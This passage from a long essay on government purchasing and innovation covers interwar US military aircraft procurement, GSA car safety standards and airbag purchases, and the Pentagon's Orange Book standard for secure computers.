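| Airframes: wing loading | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| Airframes: top speed | −0.1% | 6.7% |
| Engines: horsepower per pound | 3.9% | −1.0% |
| Engines: horsepower per litre | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Engines: horsepower per square inch of frontal area | 13.0% | 7.2% |

Airframes improved quickly after 1926. Top speeds, which had barely changed since the war, began rising fast enough to double in a little over ten years. The comparison with British aircraft is meant to rule out a worldwide breakthrough as the cause. Before 1926, American top speeds improved about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than British ones, and afterward they improved about 3 points a year faster. American wing loading also gained on British wing loading, but by too little to rule out chance.

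The engine results need more explanation because no law had made engine makers worse off. Hanlon and Jaworski argue that the military bought airframes and engines out of the same limited budget. In 1928 a fully equipped PW-9 cost about $30,000, including $11,000 for the airframe and about $9,000 for the engine. If airframe makers can charge more, the complete plane costs more, so the military buys fewer planes and engine makers sell fewer engines.

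In their model, the value of a fleet to the military grows with the number of planes raised to a power ρ. This lies between ⅓ and 1, and a lower value means that each additional plane is worth much less than the one before. Protecting airframe designs changes the engine maker's production profit as follows:

profit with protection ÷ profit without = ((3ρ − 1) ÷ 2ρ)^(ρ ÷ (1 − ρ))

In an invented case, ρ is ½ and an airframe and an engine each cost $5,000 to make. Without protection, competition holds the airframe's price at $5,000, while the engine maker bargains its price up to $10,000. At a total of $15,000, the military buys 100 planes. With protection, each supplier gets $15,000 per plane, so a plane costs $30,000 and the military buys 25. The engine maker earns twice as much on each engine but sells a quarter as many, so its profit falls from $500,000 to $250,000 and it has less reason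 to develop a better engine. The airframe maker's profit rises from zero to $250,000.

Two other changes fit this account. Before 1926, 54% of new American engine designs were liquid-cooled, a type that cost more to run but had the slim profile that fast fighters needed. Afterwards the share fell to 11%. It also fell in Italy, from 73% to 44%, but rose slightly in Britain and Germany. And by 1929 both of the leading military engine makers had merged with large airframe companies, Wright with Curtiss and Pratt & Whitney with Boeing. The model predicts such mergers under some conditions, because two separate suppliers can each add a margin so large that it reduces their joint sales.

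The evidence seems considerably stronger for airframes than for engines. Engine horsepower per litre improved faster after 1926, contrary to the theory. In the study's first version, Hanlon and Jaworski's *Spillover Effects of IP Protection in the Inter-war Aircraft Industry* (2019), growth in the same measure had slowed from 6.3% a year to 3.7%. That version used a different set of engines and a slightly different method, so the result depends a good deal on such choices.

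The rapid growth of airlines is another plausible reason for the decline of liquid-cooled engines. Airlines wanted engines that were durable and cheap to maintain, and American engine makers turned much of their attention to this market. Hanlon and Jaworski acknowledge this shift and attribute the engine makers' loss of interest in military designs to the lower profits those designs offered, but they lack consistent data on prices or profits to test this directly.

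The timing also makes the airframe result harder to interpret. Congress opened air mail to private carriers in 1925 and began to regulate and promote civil aviation in 1926, and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 set off a boom in investment. Hanlon and Jaworski reply that higher demand should have improved engines too, and that the planes they studied had few civilian equivalents. Their defence is reasonable, but the act itself also promised the industry more orders. At least part of the improvement in airframes may have come from manufacturers expecting to sell more planes, regardless of who had the right to build them.

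### Boeing's bombers

After 1926, companies took on more ambitious projects with their own money. In 1930 Boeing used what it had learned from the Monomail, an all-metal mail plane, to design a bomber at its own expense. Martin, which was about to resume business with the army, responded with a bomber it had also paid for. The army preferred Martin's plane and bought it as the B-10. Because Boeing also had an airline business, it could apply the lessons of its losing bomber to the Model 247, which first flew in 1933 and was the first modern airliner.

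Negotiated contracts were becoming a political liability. In 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled the private air mail contracts after accusations of collusion and had the Air Corps fly the mail instead. Twelve of its pilots died in accidents. A House subcommittee then investigated Benjamin Foulois, the head of the Air Corps, and demanded his dismissal, mainly because he had bought aircraft through negotiation instead of competitive bidding, Time reported. Congress returned the mail to private airlines but barred them from making aircraft, which broke up the group that included Boeing.

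The War Department then went back to open competitions. In 1934 it invited manufacturers to bring a finished multi-engine bomber to Ohio the following year, again at their own expense. Other manufacturers took "multi-engine" to mean two engines, but Boeing built a much larger plane with four, the Model 299, and by most accounts spent several hundred thousand dollars on it. The plane first flew in July 1935, and in August it made the trip of about 2,000 miles from Seattle to the test field nonstop.

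On October 30 the Model 299 crashed just after take-off because the crew had not released a lock that held the control surfaces in place while the plane was on the ground. Two men died. The plane could not complete the trials, and the army gave the main order to Douglas for a cheaper two-engine bomber, the B-18. If the army had strictly followed the result of the competition, Boeing would have earned nothing from its investment.

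But many Air Corps officers still wanted the Model 299. In January 1936 they ordered 13 for service tests, under a rule that let them buy small numbers without a competition, and the plane became the B-17. Its procurement had begun under Foulois, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *General Histories*.

Orders remained small for several years, until rearmament changed the market. In December 1938 the Air Corps drew up plans for a force of 10,000 planes, including 5,620 combat aircraft, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Manufacturers eventually built more than 12,000 B-17s. Douglas and a Lockheed subsidiary made nearly half of them, this time with drawings and help from the company that had designed the plane.

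Boeing's gamble therefore paid off well, but only because some officers were willing to work around the rules and a world war followed, which Boeing could hardly have counted on in 1934. A company with equally good engineers and less luck would have been much harder to persuade to take such a risk again.

### Did the industry subsidise the government?

Some later critics of procurement say that manufacturers subsidised the military, because the government paid less than the full cost of both the prototype and production. The claim about prototypes is true of the Curtiss scout, since Curtiss and its shareholders paid half the cost of a design that belonged to the navy.

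It is much harder to say whether the industry as a whole lost money on its government business. Profit figures are scarce for the years before several companies sold shares to the public in the late 1920s. Vander Meulen warns that even after that, companies commonly deferred development costs, planning to charge them to production contracts that usually never came, so their accounts made them look financially healthier than they were.

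A good deal of public money also went into aviation. After the war the army had no funds for new types of aircraft, but it did have money for maintenance. It divided that money among at least ten companies and army depots, which rebuilt old DH-4 bombers so thoroughly that some got new steel fuselages. According to the aviation site flyingmachines.ru, this work kept the industry alive. The government also paid for basic research through the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the predecessor of NASA, and published the results for anyone to use.

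Air mail was another source of income. *Shakeout in the Early Commercial Airframe Industry* (Jaworski and Smyth, 2018) uses data on every plane introduced in the US commercial market from 1926 to 1965. The number of manufacturers began to fall sharply in 1930, as happens in many young industries, but some firms survived with almost no commercial sales. Boeing's share of the commercial market averaged 4.3% over the 25 years before its 707 jet succeeded in 1959. Convair and its predecessors averaged 0.5% from 1931 to 1947, and then 18.8% until 1964. Car makers with such low sales disappeared. Jaworski and Smyth conclude that air mail and military contracts kept these aircraft companies going in the 1930s, and that wartime bomber contracts later gave some of them the engineering experience to succeed with airliners.

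The leading firms depended heavily on the government. Between 1927 and 1933 it accounted for two thirds of sales at Boeing's group and over 90% at Douglas. These sales don't refute the complaint that the government underpaid for design work, but they do make "subsidy" a misleading description of the whole relationship. Manufacturers often lost money on new designs and recovered some of it through production, repairs and airmail. The firms that suffered most were those, like Ordnance Engineering, that lost the production order and had nothing else to sell.

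The value of commercial sales is also uncertain. The Centennial of Flight Commission says that civilian sales first overtook military sales in the late 1920s. One estimate for 1926 to 1936 is $88 million in military purchases and $55 million in civilian ones, while industry yearbooks give nearly equal totals of $113 million and $109 million for 1925 to 1935. By any of these figures, manufacturers had a substantial civilian market, but it was mostly for small, cheap planes. In 1937 civilians bought 2,289 engines, only 88 of which produced more than 600 horsepower. The military bought 1,800, of which 1,276 produced more than 700.

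Companies could not rely on exports to sell a new design, because the government banned its sale abroad for two years after it was introduced. By then it was often out of date. A company that had developed an advanced fighter could sell it only to the army or the navy.

### Why companies kept bidding

Companies kept bidding partly because their factories needed work. In the 1920s, Time reported that a navy order for 54 planes, worth $1.56 million, would keep Martin's 800 employees busy for a year. A company that stopped bidding would have had to dismiss skilled workers it could not easily replace. Even in 1938, when the industry employed 36,000 people, a company's survival depended on its next order.

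The bidding system also let companies profit from each other's designs. Curtiss lost the order for its scout to Martin, but had itself won orders for Martin's bomber and the Orenco fighter. A sensible company might therefore keep a small design staff, enter the competitions it thought it could afford to lose, and bid on everything else. This kept the number of bidders up. Officials who looked only at the bidding would have seen a healthy market, but the system held back the planes themselves, which hardly improved.

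Military work could also pay for knowledge that a company used elsewhere. The manufacturer Grover Loening complained that a lack of government orders might force him to stop his commercial work, because no private company could bear the development costs alone. After the late 1920s, large military planes became the starting point for airliners, and Boeing and Douglas could treat some of their spending on bombers as an investment in airliners too.

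Finally, many of the founders loved aircraft and were optimistic about their own designs, so they were willing to accept odds that an ordinary investor would have refused. The services benefited from this for years.

Manufacturers' willingness to fund development themselves had limits. Around the start of the Second World War, Lockheed spent $25,000 on a paper design for a jet engine, then spent two years trying to get the government to fund a $1 million demonstration. Neither Lockheed nor Northrop would invest heavily unless the War Department underwrote almost the entire cost, according to a 1967 paper by Robert Perry quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Costs, requirements, and the development of the jet engine*. Perry attributed much of this to the complexity of Lockheed's design. The British and German inventors of the jet engine had each reached a first demonstration for no more than $75,000.

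## Seat belts and airbags in government cars, 1964 to the 1980s

American carmakers sold mainly to the public, so they did not depend on the federal government. A company that disliked an agency's terms could refuse them without losing much business, unlike an aircraft maker in the 1920s. Congress still tried to improve cars through the government's own purchases, two years before it regulated cars for everyone.

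Carmakers had long argued that careless drivers caused accidents and that a car therefore only had to be safe in normal use, and the public and the courts accepted this. *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978) reports that companies nearly always chose styling over safety when the two conflicted. They budgeted hardly anything for safety research because they thought that talk of safety depressed sales and that buyers would not pay for safer designs. In terms of the acceptance condition, they expected safety features to bring no gain in other sales and perhaps a loss.

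Some doctors and others who saw the results of crashes disagreed. Since accidents would keep happening, they wanted cars that did less harm to the people inside. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, began hearings on the subject in 1956, and the most important law to come out of them applied only to government cars.

### What the government required

*Public Law 88-515* (1964) barred the U.S. government from buying any car that lacked the "reasonable passenger safety devices" required by the head of the GSA, the purchasing agency that would draft a contract clause for AI models some sixty years later. The law covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive agencies, but exempted vehicles for combat and field training. The GSA had one year to publish its standards. Carmakers then had a year and 90 days to comply, and would get the same notice of any later change. The law provided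 no money for development, so carmakers could recover their costs only through the price of the car.

The GSA's proposals appeared in the Federal Register (1965) on January 26. The final version, the Federal Supply Service's *Standard safety devices for automotive vehicles* (1965), is dated June 30, 1965, and took effect on September 28, 1966, as the 1967 models were reaching dealers.

There were 17 standards for that model year. The General Services Administration (GSA), advised by six outside safety experts, raised the number to 26 for 1968 models, according to its *Administrator's Annual Report, Fiscal Year 1966*. One of the first, a single page long, was *Padded instrument panel and visors for automotive vehicles* (1965). Another was *Exhaust emission control system for automotive vehicles* (1965), which seems to go beyond the scope of a law about passenger safety. GSA standards also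 covered brakes, tires, lights, mirrors, door latches, seat mountings, fuel tanks and the steering column, which could impale the driver in a collision.

The GSA's contribution to seat belts was limited to a standard for the anchorages that hold them in place. When the government later made belts compulsory in all cars, it based the rule on what the industry was already doing.

Carmakers also put the new equipment in cars sold to the public. In 1966 General Motors announced that all its 1967 models would have a collapsible steering column and independent front and rear brakes, Time reported. That autumn almost all new American models had both features as standard, along with four-way flashers and extra padding, according to Time's *The Safety Lines*.

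### A very small customer

In fiscal 1976 the federal fleet had 425,226 vehicles, only 88,113 of them sedans, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uncle Sam's Fleet Expanding* (1977). The country already had about 90 million motor vehicles in the mid-1960s, so the government owned less than 0.5% of the total. Its share of new purchases may have been higher if agencies replaced their vehicles sooner than private owners did, but even if they did so twice as often, the government would have bought less than 1% of new vehicles.

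By law, the GSA could pay no more than $1,500, wholesale, for a new sedan. Heinz Abersfeller, who ran the agency's supply service, told a Senate subcommittee in 1968 that this limit was the main problem in buying cars. *Whither are we going?* (Walberg, 1968) quotes a Wall Street Journal headline that also mentioned rising prices and a lack of bids. The GSA was thinking of switching to compact cars, possibly including foreign ones. Congress had told the agency to demand more equipment while limiting what it could pay, so once a car's price reached the limit, the cost of any further feature came out of the carmaker's margin. Carmakers could decline to bid if they found that margin too small.

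The government's orders alone would have given carmakers little reason to change their ordinary cars. But a dashboard or steering column is part of a car's basic design, and a separate version for a few thousand government sedans would have needed its own tooling and testing. A company that was going to make the part anyway probably found it cheaper to put it in every car.

The standards also gave the public an official list of what a safe car should have, which was awkward for anyone selling cars without those features. *Looking Ahead to Safety Action*, an editorial in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, predicted that the GSA's requirements would tend to become the minimum for everyone and a basis for legislation. Carmakers had far more to lose from a law covering all their sales than from losing the government's orders. Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, had argued in the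 1950s that the government might intervene if the industry did not deal with accidents.

### From purchasing standards to national standards

Congress intervened in 1966. Ralph Nader, a little-known lawyer, had attacked the industry in his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and General Motors had hired detectives to look into his private life. When this came out at a Senate hearing, the book became a bestseller. The carmakers at first wanted no federal law. They then proposed leaving the standards largely to a commission of the states. Finally, they accepted mandatory federal standards but asked that the commission keep a major role. President Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on September 9.

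The act required the first national standards by January 31, 1967, less than five months later. The new safety agency had little time for research, so it relied mainly on a list from the GSA and another from the carmakers. The carmakers had chosen standards they could meet with existing technology and factories.

According to Bunch and Kubacki, 16 of the first 22 standards for passenger cars came wholly or partly from the GSA's standards. Of the other six, two were based on engineers' existing standards, one was based on the Commerce Department's rules for seat belts, and one, for wheel nuts and discs, had no supporting research.

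The steering column standard grew out of crash studies, mainly at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, which had found that an energy-absorbing column would prevent many injuries and deaths. Manufacturers, chiefly a division of General Motors, then worked on such columns for more than eight years. The GSA adopted a standard based on the crash research, and the safety agency rewrote it as a rule for all cars. The standard limited the force on a dummy's chest to 2,500 pounds when the dummy hit the steering wheel at 15 miles an hour. By then every General Motors car and some Chryslers met the standard, so it mainly affected companies that had been slower to act.

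In 1970 the agency proposed raising the speed to 20 miles an hour and cutting the force to 1,200 pounds. A body has about 78% more energy at 20 miles an hour than at 15. Assuming a steady force, a column would have to give way over roughly 3.7 times the distance to absorb that energy with less than half the force. Manufacturers objected, and the agency dropped the proposal as unreasonably severe.

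Most of the first standards caused much less trouble. Carmakers sued over one that came from the GSA, on protecting occupants from the car's interior, and the agency replaced it with a version the two sides worked out together. The industry regarded nearly all the others as good standards, according to Arch Doty, who monitored safety rules for the manufacturers' association until 1977. Doty was an industry veteran speaking in hindsight, but his account fits the fact that most of the equipment was already in production. The GSA's standards probably passed into law so easily because they required little that carmakers could not already do.

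The GSA became less influential once there was a regulator. Bunch and Kubacki trace to the GSA only one of ten new passenger car standards from 1969 to 1971 (head restraints) and one of ten from the following years (a revision of the brake standard). In 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board urged the GSA to "again undertake" advanced standards for government cars. The board suggested grades and labels that could also help ordinary buyers, and wanted the regulator to learn from how the safer government cars performed before setting higher standards for everyone. The GSA can still set safety requirements for government cars under the U.S. Code's *Safety Standards for Motor Vehicles*.

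The purchasing law's effect on the 1967 models is hard to separate from that of the coming regulation. The GSA's standards took effect 19 days after Johnson signed the safety act, and General Motors (GM) had announced its new steering columns and brakes earlier that year, when it was under pressure from both the purchasing law and the expected regulation. GM's engineers had also begun work on the steering column well before the 1964 law.

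Henry Ford II, the head of Ford, warned in 1967 that the proposed crash standards would shut down the industry, but conceded on television ten years later that cars would not have become as safe without a federal law. Nader recalls both statements in Common Dreams (2016). Nader had campaigned for the law, but Ford had no obvious reason to praise it. The purchasing standards probably shaped the first regulations more than they persuaded carmakers to change all their cars. Regulators had less than five months to write a list of standards, so having one to copy helped them a good deal.

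### Five thousand Ford Tempos

With airbags, the regulation came first. In November 1970 the National Highway Safety Bureau announced that new cars would need passive restraints, which protect people automatically, from July 1973. The airbag was the obvious candidate. Ford joined a lawsuit to block the requirement, but General Motors did not, and its president called the airbag "extremely reliable".

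After years of delay, the Reagan administration cancelled a later version of the requirement in 1981, and State Farm and other insurers sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not adequately justified the cancellation. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule in July 1984. It required carmakers to phase in automatic protection, beginning with 1987 models, unless states with two thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. Carmakers could comply with either airbags or automatic seat belts.

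Meanwhile, the GSA bought 5,000 Ford Tempo sedans with factory-fitted driver's airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to the bureau that had announced the 1970 requirement, paid to equip them. When Ford delivered the cars on February 7, 1985, Dole said she hoped the purchase would encourage manufacturers to offer airbags to everyone and encourage private companies to buy them for their fleets (*Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars*, 1985).

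The government therefore paid extra for the safety feature, which it had not committed to doing in 1964. Ford could not have recovered much development spending from its ordinary profit on 5,000 cars. Unlike a padded dashboard, the airbag could be installed in some Tempos and not others, so Ford could supply the government without changing the cars it sold to the public. It is unclear from Dole's remarks whether the extra payment covered only parts and installation or also some of Ford's development costs.

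The purchase let NHTSA see how airbags performed on the road. The agency planned to send investigators to any accident involving the Tempos, and it also supported fitting airbags to 539 state police cars. Across its airbag fleets, NHTSA counted 167 deployments in crashes and knew of no case in which a bag had failed to deploy as designed. Two bags inflated without a crash, but nobody was hurt.

These results helped counter the fear that airbags would often fail or go off at random, but they could not rule out rarer failures. With no failures in 167 crashes, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1.8%, at 95% confidence. The counts also do not measure how many injuries the airbags prevented, which would require a comparison with similar crashes in cars without airbags.

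In April 1987 the GSA announced it was buying another 1,500 Ford compacts with driver's airbags. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987), the contract was worth $12 million, which works out to $8,000 per car, including the airbag.

The government's purchases were probably not the main reason that airbags spread. By the time the first Tempos arrived, insurers' victory in court had already led to Dole's rule, which could eventually apply to every new car that carmakers sold. The purchases may have had more influence on how carmakers chose to comply. Automatic belts were a cheaper way to meet the rule, so evidence that airbags worked reliably could help persuade manufacturers and fleet buyers to choose them instead. Congress removed that choice in 1991 by requiring airbags in all new passenger cars by the 1998 model year.

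## The Pentagon's computer security standard, 1983 to the 1990s

In August 1983 the US Defense Department published a standard for secure computers, which people soon called the Orange Book after the color of its cover. It set out how a computer should keep secrets from users not cleared to see them. The department expected commercial manufacturers to build such computers and sell them to everyone. Nobody had yet shown that a computer could meet the standard's highest class, whereas carmakers already knew how to pad a dashboard when the government asked for it.

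### From funded research to a published standard

Early computers ran one user's program at a time, so an agency could protect secret work by locking the machine in a vault. In the 1960s manufacturers began selling time-sharing computers, which many people could use at once from separate terminals. This put secret and ordinary data in the same memory. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command wanted to use one machine for all its flights, a few of which were secret, and to let staff without clearance use it too. In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the Pentagon that existing technology couldn't do this safely.

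A second panel reported in 1972 that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million research programme (MacKenzie and Pottinger 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). The panel assumed that the government would pay for the research, write a specification and invite bids. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, points out that it hardly mentioned the commercial computer industry, which had many other customers. Lipner himself worked on the Airlift Command's problem in the early 1970s and later managed one of the most ambitious attempts to meet the standard.

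At first the government did pay. The Air Force, the Pentagon's research agency ARPA and the manufacturer Honeywell shared the cost of a secure version of Multics, an operating system (the program that controls a computer and runs its other programs). But some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, and the funding collapsed in 1976. ARPA later funded or co-funded at least four other secure operating systems, nearly all at research contractors that did not sell computers to the public.

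Steve Walker, who had run this research at ARPA, moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. He wanted manufacturers to add security to the normal products they sold to anyone, and a government centre to judge how well they had done. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protected government communications, usually told its contractors exactly what to build, and manufacturers seem to have disliked that more than Walker's approach. Walker first suggested a self-governing office inside the NSA, without success. He then proposed a federal centre at the National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk and said he would go to the president to stop that, but then offered to support the earlier idea. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981.

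### What the classes required

The Orange Book had seven classes, from D (the weakest) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (the strongest). In the C classes, access control was *discretionary*, meaning that a file's owner decided who else could read it. This does not stop a dishonest owner from passing on a secret, or a hidden program from doing so using the owner's access without the owner's knowledge.

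From B1 upwards, access control was also *mandatory*. The system gave each file a label such as Secret or Top Secret and enforced two rules that the file's owner could not change. Someone cleared only for Secret could not read a Top Secret file, and a program working with Top Secret data could not write to a file that people with lower clearances could read.

| Class | Access control | Structure of the system | Evidence |
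| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C2 | Discretionary; individual logins, a record of security-related actions, and no leftover data in reused storage | No special design | Security tests and a basic description of the design |
| B2 | Discretionary and mandatory, covering the whole system | Security-critical parts separate from the rest; a search for hidden leaks | A formal model of the security rules |
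| A1 | The same as B3, which tightened B2 | A small, protected core that checks every access, as in B3 | Formal specification, with proof and argument that it fits the model |

The hidden leaks are called *covert channels*. A program handling secrets could, for example, keep the processor busy for longer or shorter periods while another program timed the delays and read them as a code. Engineers found they could not close every channel on a shared computer, and closing many slowed the machine for legitimate users, so they tried to make the remaining channels too slow to be useful.

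A1 required the same security features as B3 but stronger evidence that the design was sound. Vendors had to use an approved verification program to help show that the system's specification agreed with its security model. They did not have to prove that the finished code matched the specification. Two specialists in automated proof, Robert Boyer and J Moore, called this a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a sound design gives little assurance about a program that doesn't follow it. Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI replied that proving the code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that a vendor would have released several new versions before anyone finished a complete proof.

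Demanding more was hard because verifying code was slow and few people could do it. On one early project, which proved a program of just over 4,000 lines, trained specialists verified between two and six lines a day. At that rate, a system of 50,000 lines would take roughly 33 to 100 person-years, assuming 250 working days a year and that the larger size added no difficulty. There were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

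### How an evaluation ran

A manufacturer submitted its finished product and documents to the centre. A team of government employees and staff from federally funded research centres then decided whether the product met the requirements of a class. If it did, the centre added that version to its Evaluated Products List. The government provided the evaluators, and the manufacturer paid for the engineering, the documents and the people who answered the evaluators' questions.

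IBM was among the first to be surprised by its rating. A draft of the standard had named IBM's RACF security software as an example of C2, but in 1984 RACF received only C1. People at the time thought this was because RACF didn't clear old data from storage before a new file used the space. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the computer too much. A rival product, ACF2, included the feature and got C2 at about the same time.

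Other requirements became clear only after vendors had begun work. C2 called for access controls on "named objects", and evaluators and vendors then had to settle whether that covered, for instance, the channels through which programs exchange messages. The centre set up an online forum for such questions, which collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In a 1988 entry, an evaluator wrote that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. The centre also published guides to parts of the standard. NIST (1985), the catalogue record at the government's standards institute, lists guides on configuration management, distribution and facility management that appeared in 1988 and 1989, five or six years after the Orange Book.

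The standard required little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more because they could not otherwise understand the products. Vendors hired people to write documents that their own programmers did not use. The evaluators had a reasonable case, since a company's existing documents often left out parts of the product or described an older version. But a vendor that had already adapted its product could not easily refuse, which made this a mild form of hold-up.

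### The expected market and "C2 by '92"

The centre expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, which its staff called "training wheels", and then build new systems for B2 and above. The staff assumed that customers, including private companies, would want mandatory controls once they could buy them.

By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or higher, and both had come out of the earlier government-funded research. The centre had meanwhile shifted its focus to the lower classes under the slogan "C2 by '92". In 1987 a government committee on information security had required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The policy gave manufacturers a clearer reason to seek C2 but no new reason to seek a higher rating.

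| Completed evaluations | 1984–1990 | 1991–1998 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 | 32 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| All classes | 20 | 56 | 76 |

These totals, drawn from Lipner's figures, make the later years look better than they were because they count new versions of the same product separately and include some databases and network components. The 12 later evaluations at B2 and above came from projects already under way or new versions of older systems, and Lipner found no new projects aimed at those classes. The deadline also passed before most of the results arrived. The centre had completed 30 evaluations by the end of 1992, and 28 more in 1994 and 1995 alone.

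Lipner thinks the policy worked at C2, largely by default. Most manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated, so an agency would have found it hard to buy one with no C2 evaluation in its history. But agencies may not have used the evaluated version or kept the required settings. In the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drive disabled, and few offices probably used it that way.

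### Digital's VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, one of the largest American computer makers, tried to go straight to an A1 rating with a product for its popular VAX computers. The company began planning in 1981, before the Orange Book came out, and a feasibility study in 1982 was favourable.

A new secure operating system would have forced customers to replace their software. Digital's engineers avoided this by building a *virtual machine monitor*, a layer beneath the operating system that makes one computer behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine could run Digital's usual VMS or ULTRIX-32 operating system and its normal applications. An agency could keep Secret work in one virtual machine and Top Secret work in another, while the monitor, called the security kernel, controlled what passed between them. In *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*, Karger, Zurko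 and colleagues describe how the hardware, the processor's built-in instructions and the software all had to contribute to security.

A research prototype was running by 1984. The kernel eventually grew to almost 50,000 executable statements, which was large for a program meant to be small enough to analyse. The team did not finish the kernel's formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines.

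Full testing at customers' sites began in late 1989. The team considered the test highly successful and thought the kernel could earn an A1 rating. But the kernel ran on VAX models that were by then slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones. To save time, the team had also left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. Many of these customers were replacing shared computers with individual workstations.

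Export controls threatened to shrink the market further. The State Department restricted operating systems rated B3 or A1, the standard's two highest ratings, so heavily that Digital expected to lose many sales even in friendly NATO countries. The NSA had a reason to support such limits, because secure computers would make foreign governments harder to spy on.

Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 without putting it on sale. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling it was a better business decision than supporting an unprofitable product. Digital had plans to add the missing features and move to newer hardware, but Lipner did not believe that sales would ever repay the cost. Others on the team thought there were enough potential users. The cancellation left both views untested, but Digital had strong reason to give a nearly finished product a chance, since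 it had already spent nine years funding the work.

### Honeywell's SCOMP

Honeywell did bring an A1 product to market. SCOMP, short for Secure Communications Processor, began as a secure link between a Multics computer and its users' terminals. When the Multics project ended, ARPA helped pay to turn SCOMP into a small computer with its own Unix-like operating system. In 1985 it became the first system to receive an A1 rating.

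The proof took a lot of work. Honeywell's kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the trusted software outside it had roughly another 10,000. The approved verification programs were slow and could not process the whole specification, so engineers checked many parts by hand.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original systems and never broke even on them, although the government had paid for at least some of the development. When the company considered a new version on better hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would open up at most 5% more of the market than B3. The two classes had the same security features, so the formal proof would add at most about 5% to sales, or one or two machines on a volume of 30. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

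The next A1 rating went in 1991 to Blacker, a set of devices that the System Development Corporation had begun building in 1984 for the Pentagon's own data network. The evaluation alone took five years. It is hard to find a case from this period in which the prospect of commercial sales was enough to produce a successful A1 product.

### Why only the modest features spread

The Pentagon was still an important customer for computers. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* suggests that a standard quickly becomes important when the government both writes it and buys much of what meets it. This explains the response to C2 well. A company could add C2's individual logins, access controls and activity records to the operating system it sold to everybody, and banks and civilian agencies also had a use for them.

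Few other customers wanted systems rated above C2. Commercial users did not have the military's system of clearances, and banks worried more about unauthorised changes to an account than about a clerk reading the wrong file. Mandatory controls could also be awkward for the military. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried them in an experimental message system, the system was almost unusable because people handling messages at several levels of secrecy kept needing exceptions to the rules. Each exception for a "trusted" program weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to provide.

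With few buyers, the cost per system became very large. In a hypothetical example, if a C2 feature costs $3 million and goes into 30,000 copies of an operating system, each copy must bring in another $100. If A1 costs an extra $9 million and only 30 customers want it, each must pay another $300,000. The manufacturer also had to finance the work for years. Evaluators examined one fixed version while competitors kept improving their products, so the manufacturer ended up selling an older machine.

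Agencies then often chose a cheaper, newer computer over an expensive, outdated secure one. C. Bonneau, who gave MacKenzie and Pottinger the sales figures for SCOMP, recalled requests for bids that implied strong security requirements, which agencies then waived or weakened. An official who needed a working system that year had good reason to do this. But each waiver gave manufacturers less reason to rely on the next request, and the resulting lack of products made further waivers more likely. A purchase commitment could have reduced this risk, but the buyer would have had to accept an older machine at a high price.

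Bernard Peters of the NSA predicted in 1967 that a properly designed secure system would cost perhaps 10% more than a minimally acceptable one. His estimate covered the core of the operating system and left out the costs of evaluation, lost exports and delays of several years, all of which manufacturers paid.

### The standard's influence and its replacement

Walker continued to defend the single scale of classes, arguing that a programme manager could know that B2 was stronger than C2, and where to use it, without understanding what went into a B2 system. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a practitioner's blog post for the standard's 30th anniversary in 2013, calls the combinations of features and evidence well thought out but says that fixing them in packages was both a strength and a problem. For example, a buyer who wanted a very simple device with very strong proof had no suitable class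 to ask for.

The Orange Book also collected principles that researchers had tested over the previous decade. According to Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, many of them considered these principles the soundest available, although the classes were explicitly meant for standalone computers. That soon became a serious limitation as computers were networked. Some of the high-security work lasted. A descendant of SCOMP was still on sale in 2014, and Digital drew on its experience with virtual machines when designing the later Alpha processor. More than twenty years after the VAX project was cancelled, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko (2012), in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*, still found useful lessons in it on access control, layering and verification.

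The main features required for a C2 rating are now common in ordinary operating systems, which is the strongest evidence of the standard's wider influence. Most major manufacturers sought the rating, and evaluation made them work on security they might otherwise have postponed. But they may have added many of the same features anyway as more people shared computers and connected them to networks. Lipner leaves that question open, but thinks the standard did more harm than good because it led researchers and vendors to spend effort on mandatory controls and paperwork that few customers valued. He does not estimate how much harm weaker C2 products would have done to their users, which could change that conclusion.

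Other countries meanwhile created their own evaluation schemes, so a manufacturer that sold internationally might have to pay for two evaluations of the same product. In 1999 the United States and its partners signed an agreement on the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and the main European standard. The Common Criteria largely separated security features from the strength of the evidence that they worked, so a buyer could ask for simple features backed by strong evidence.

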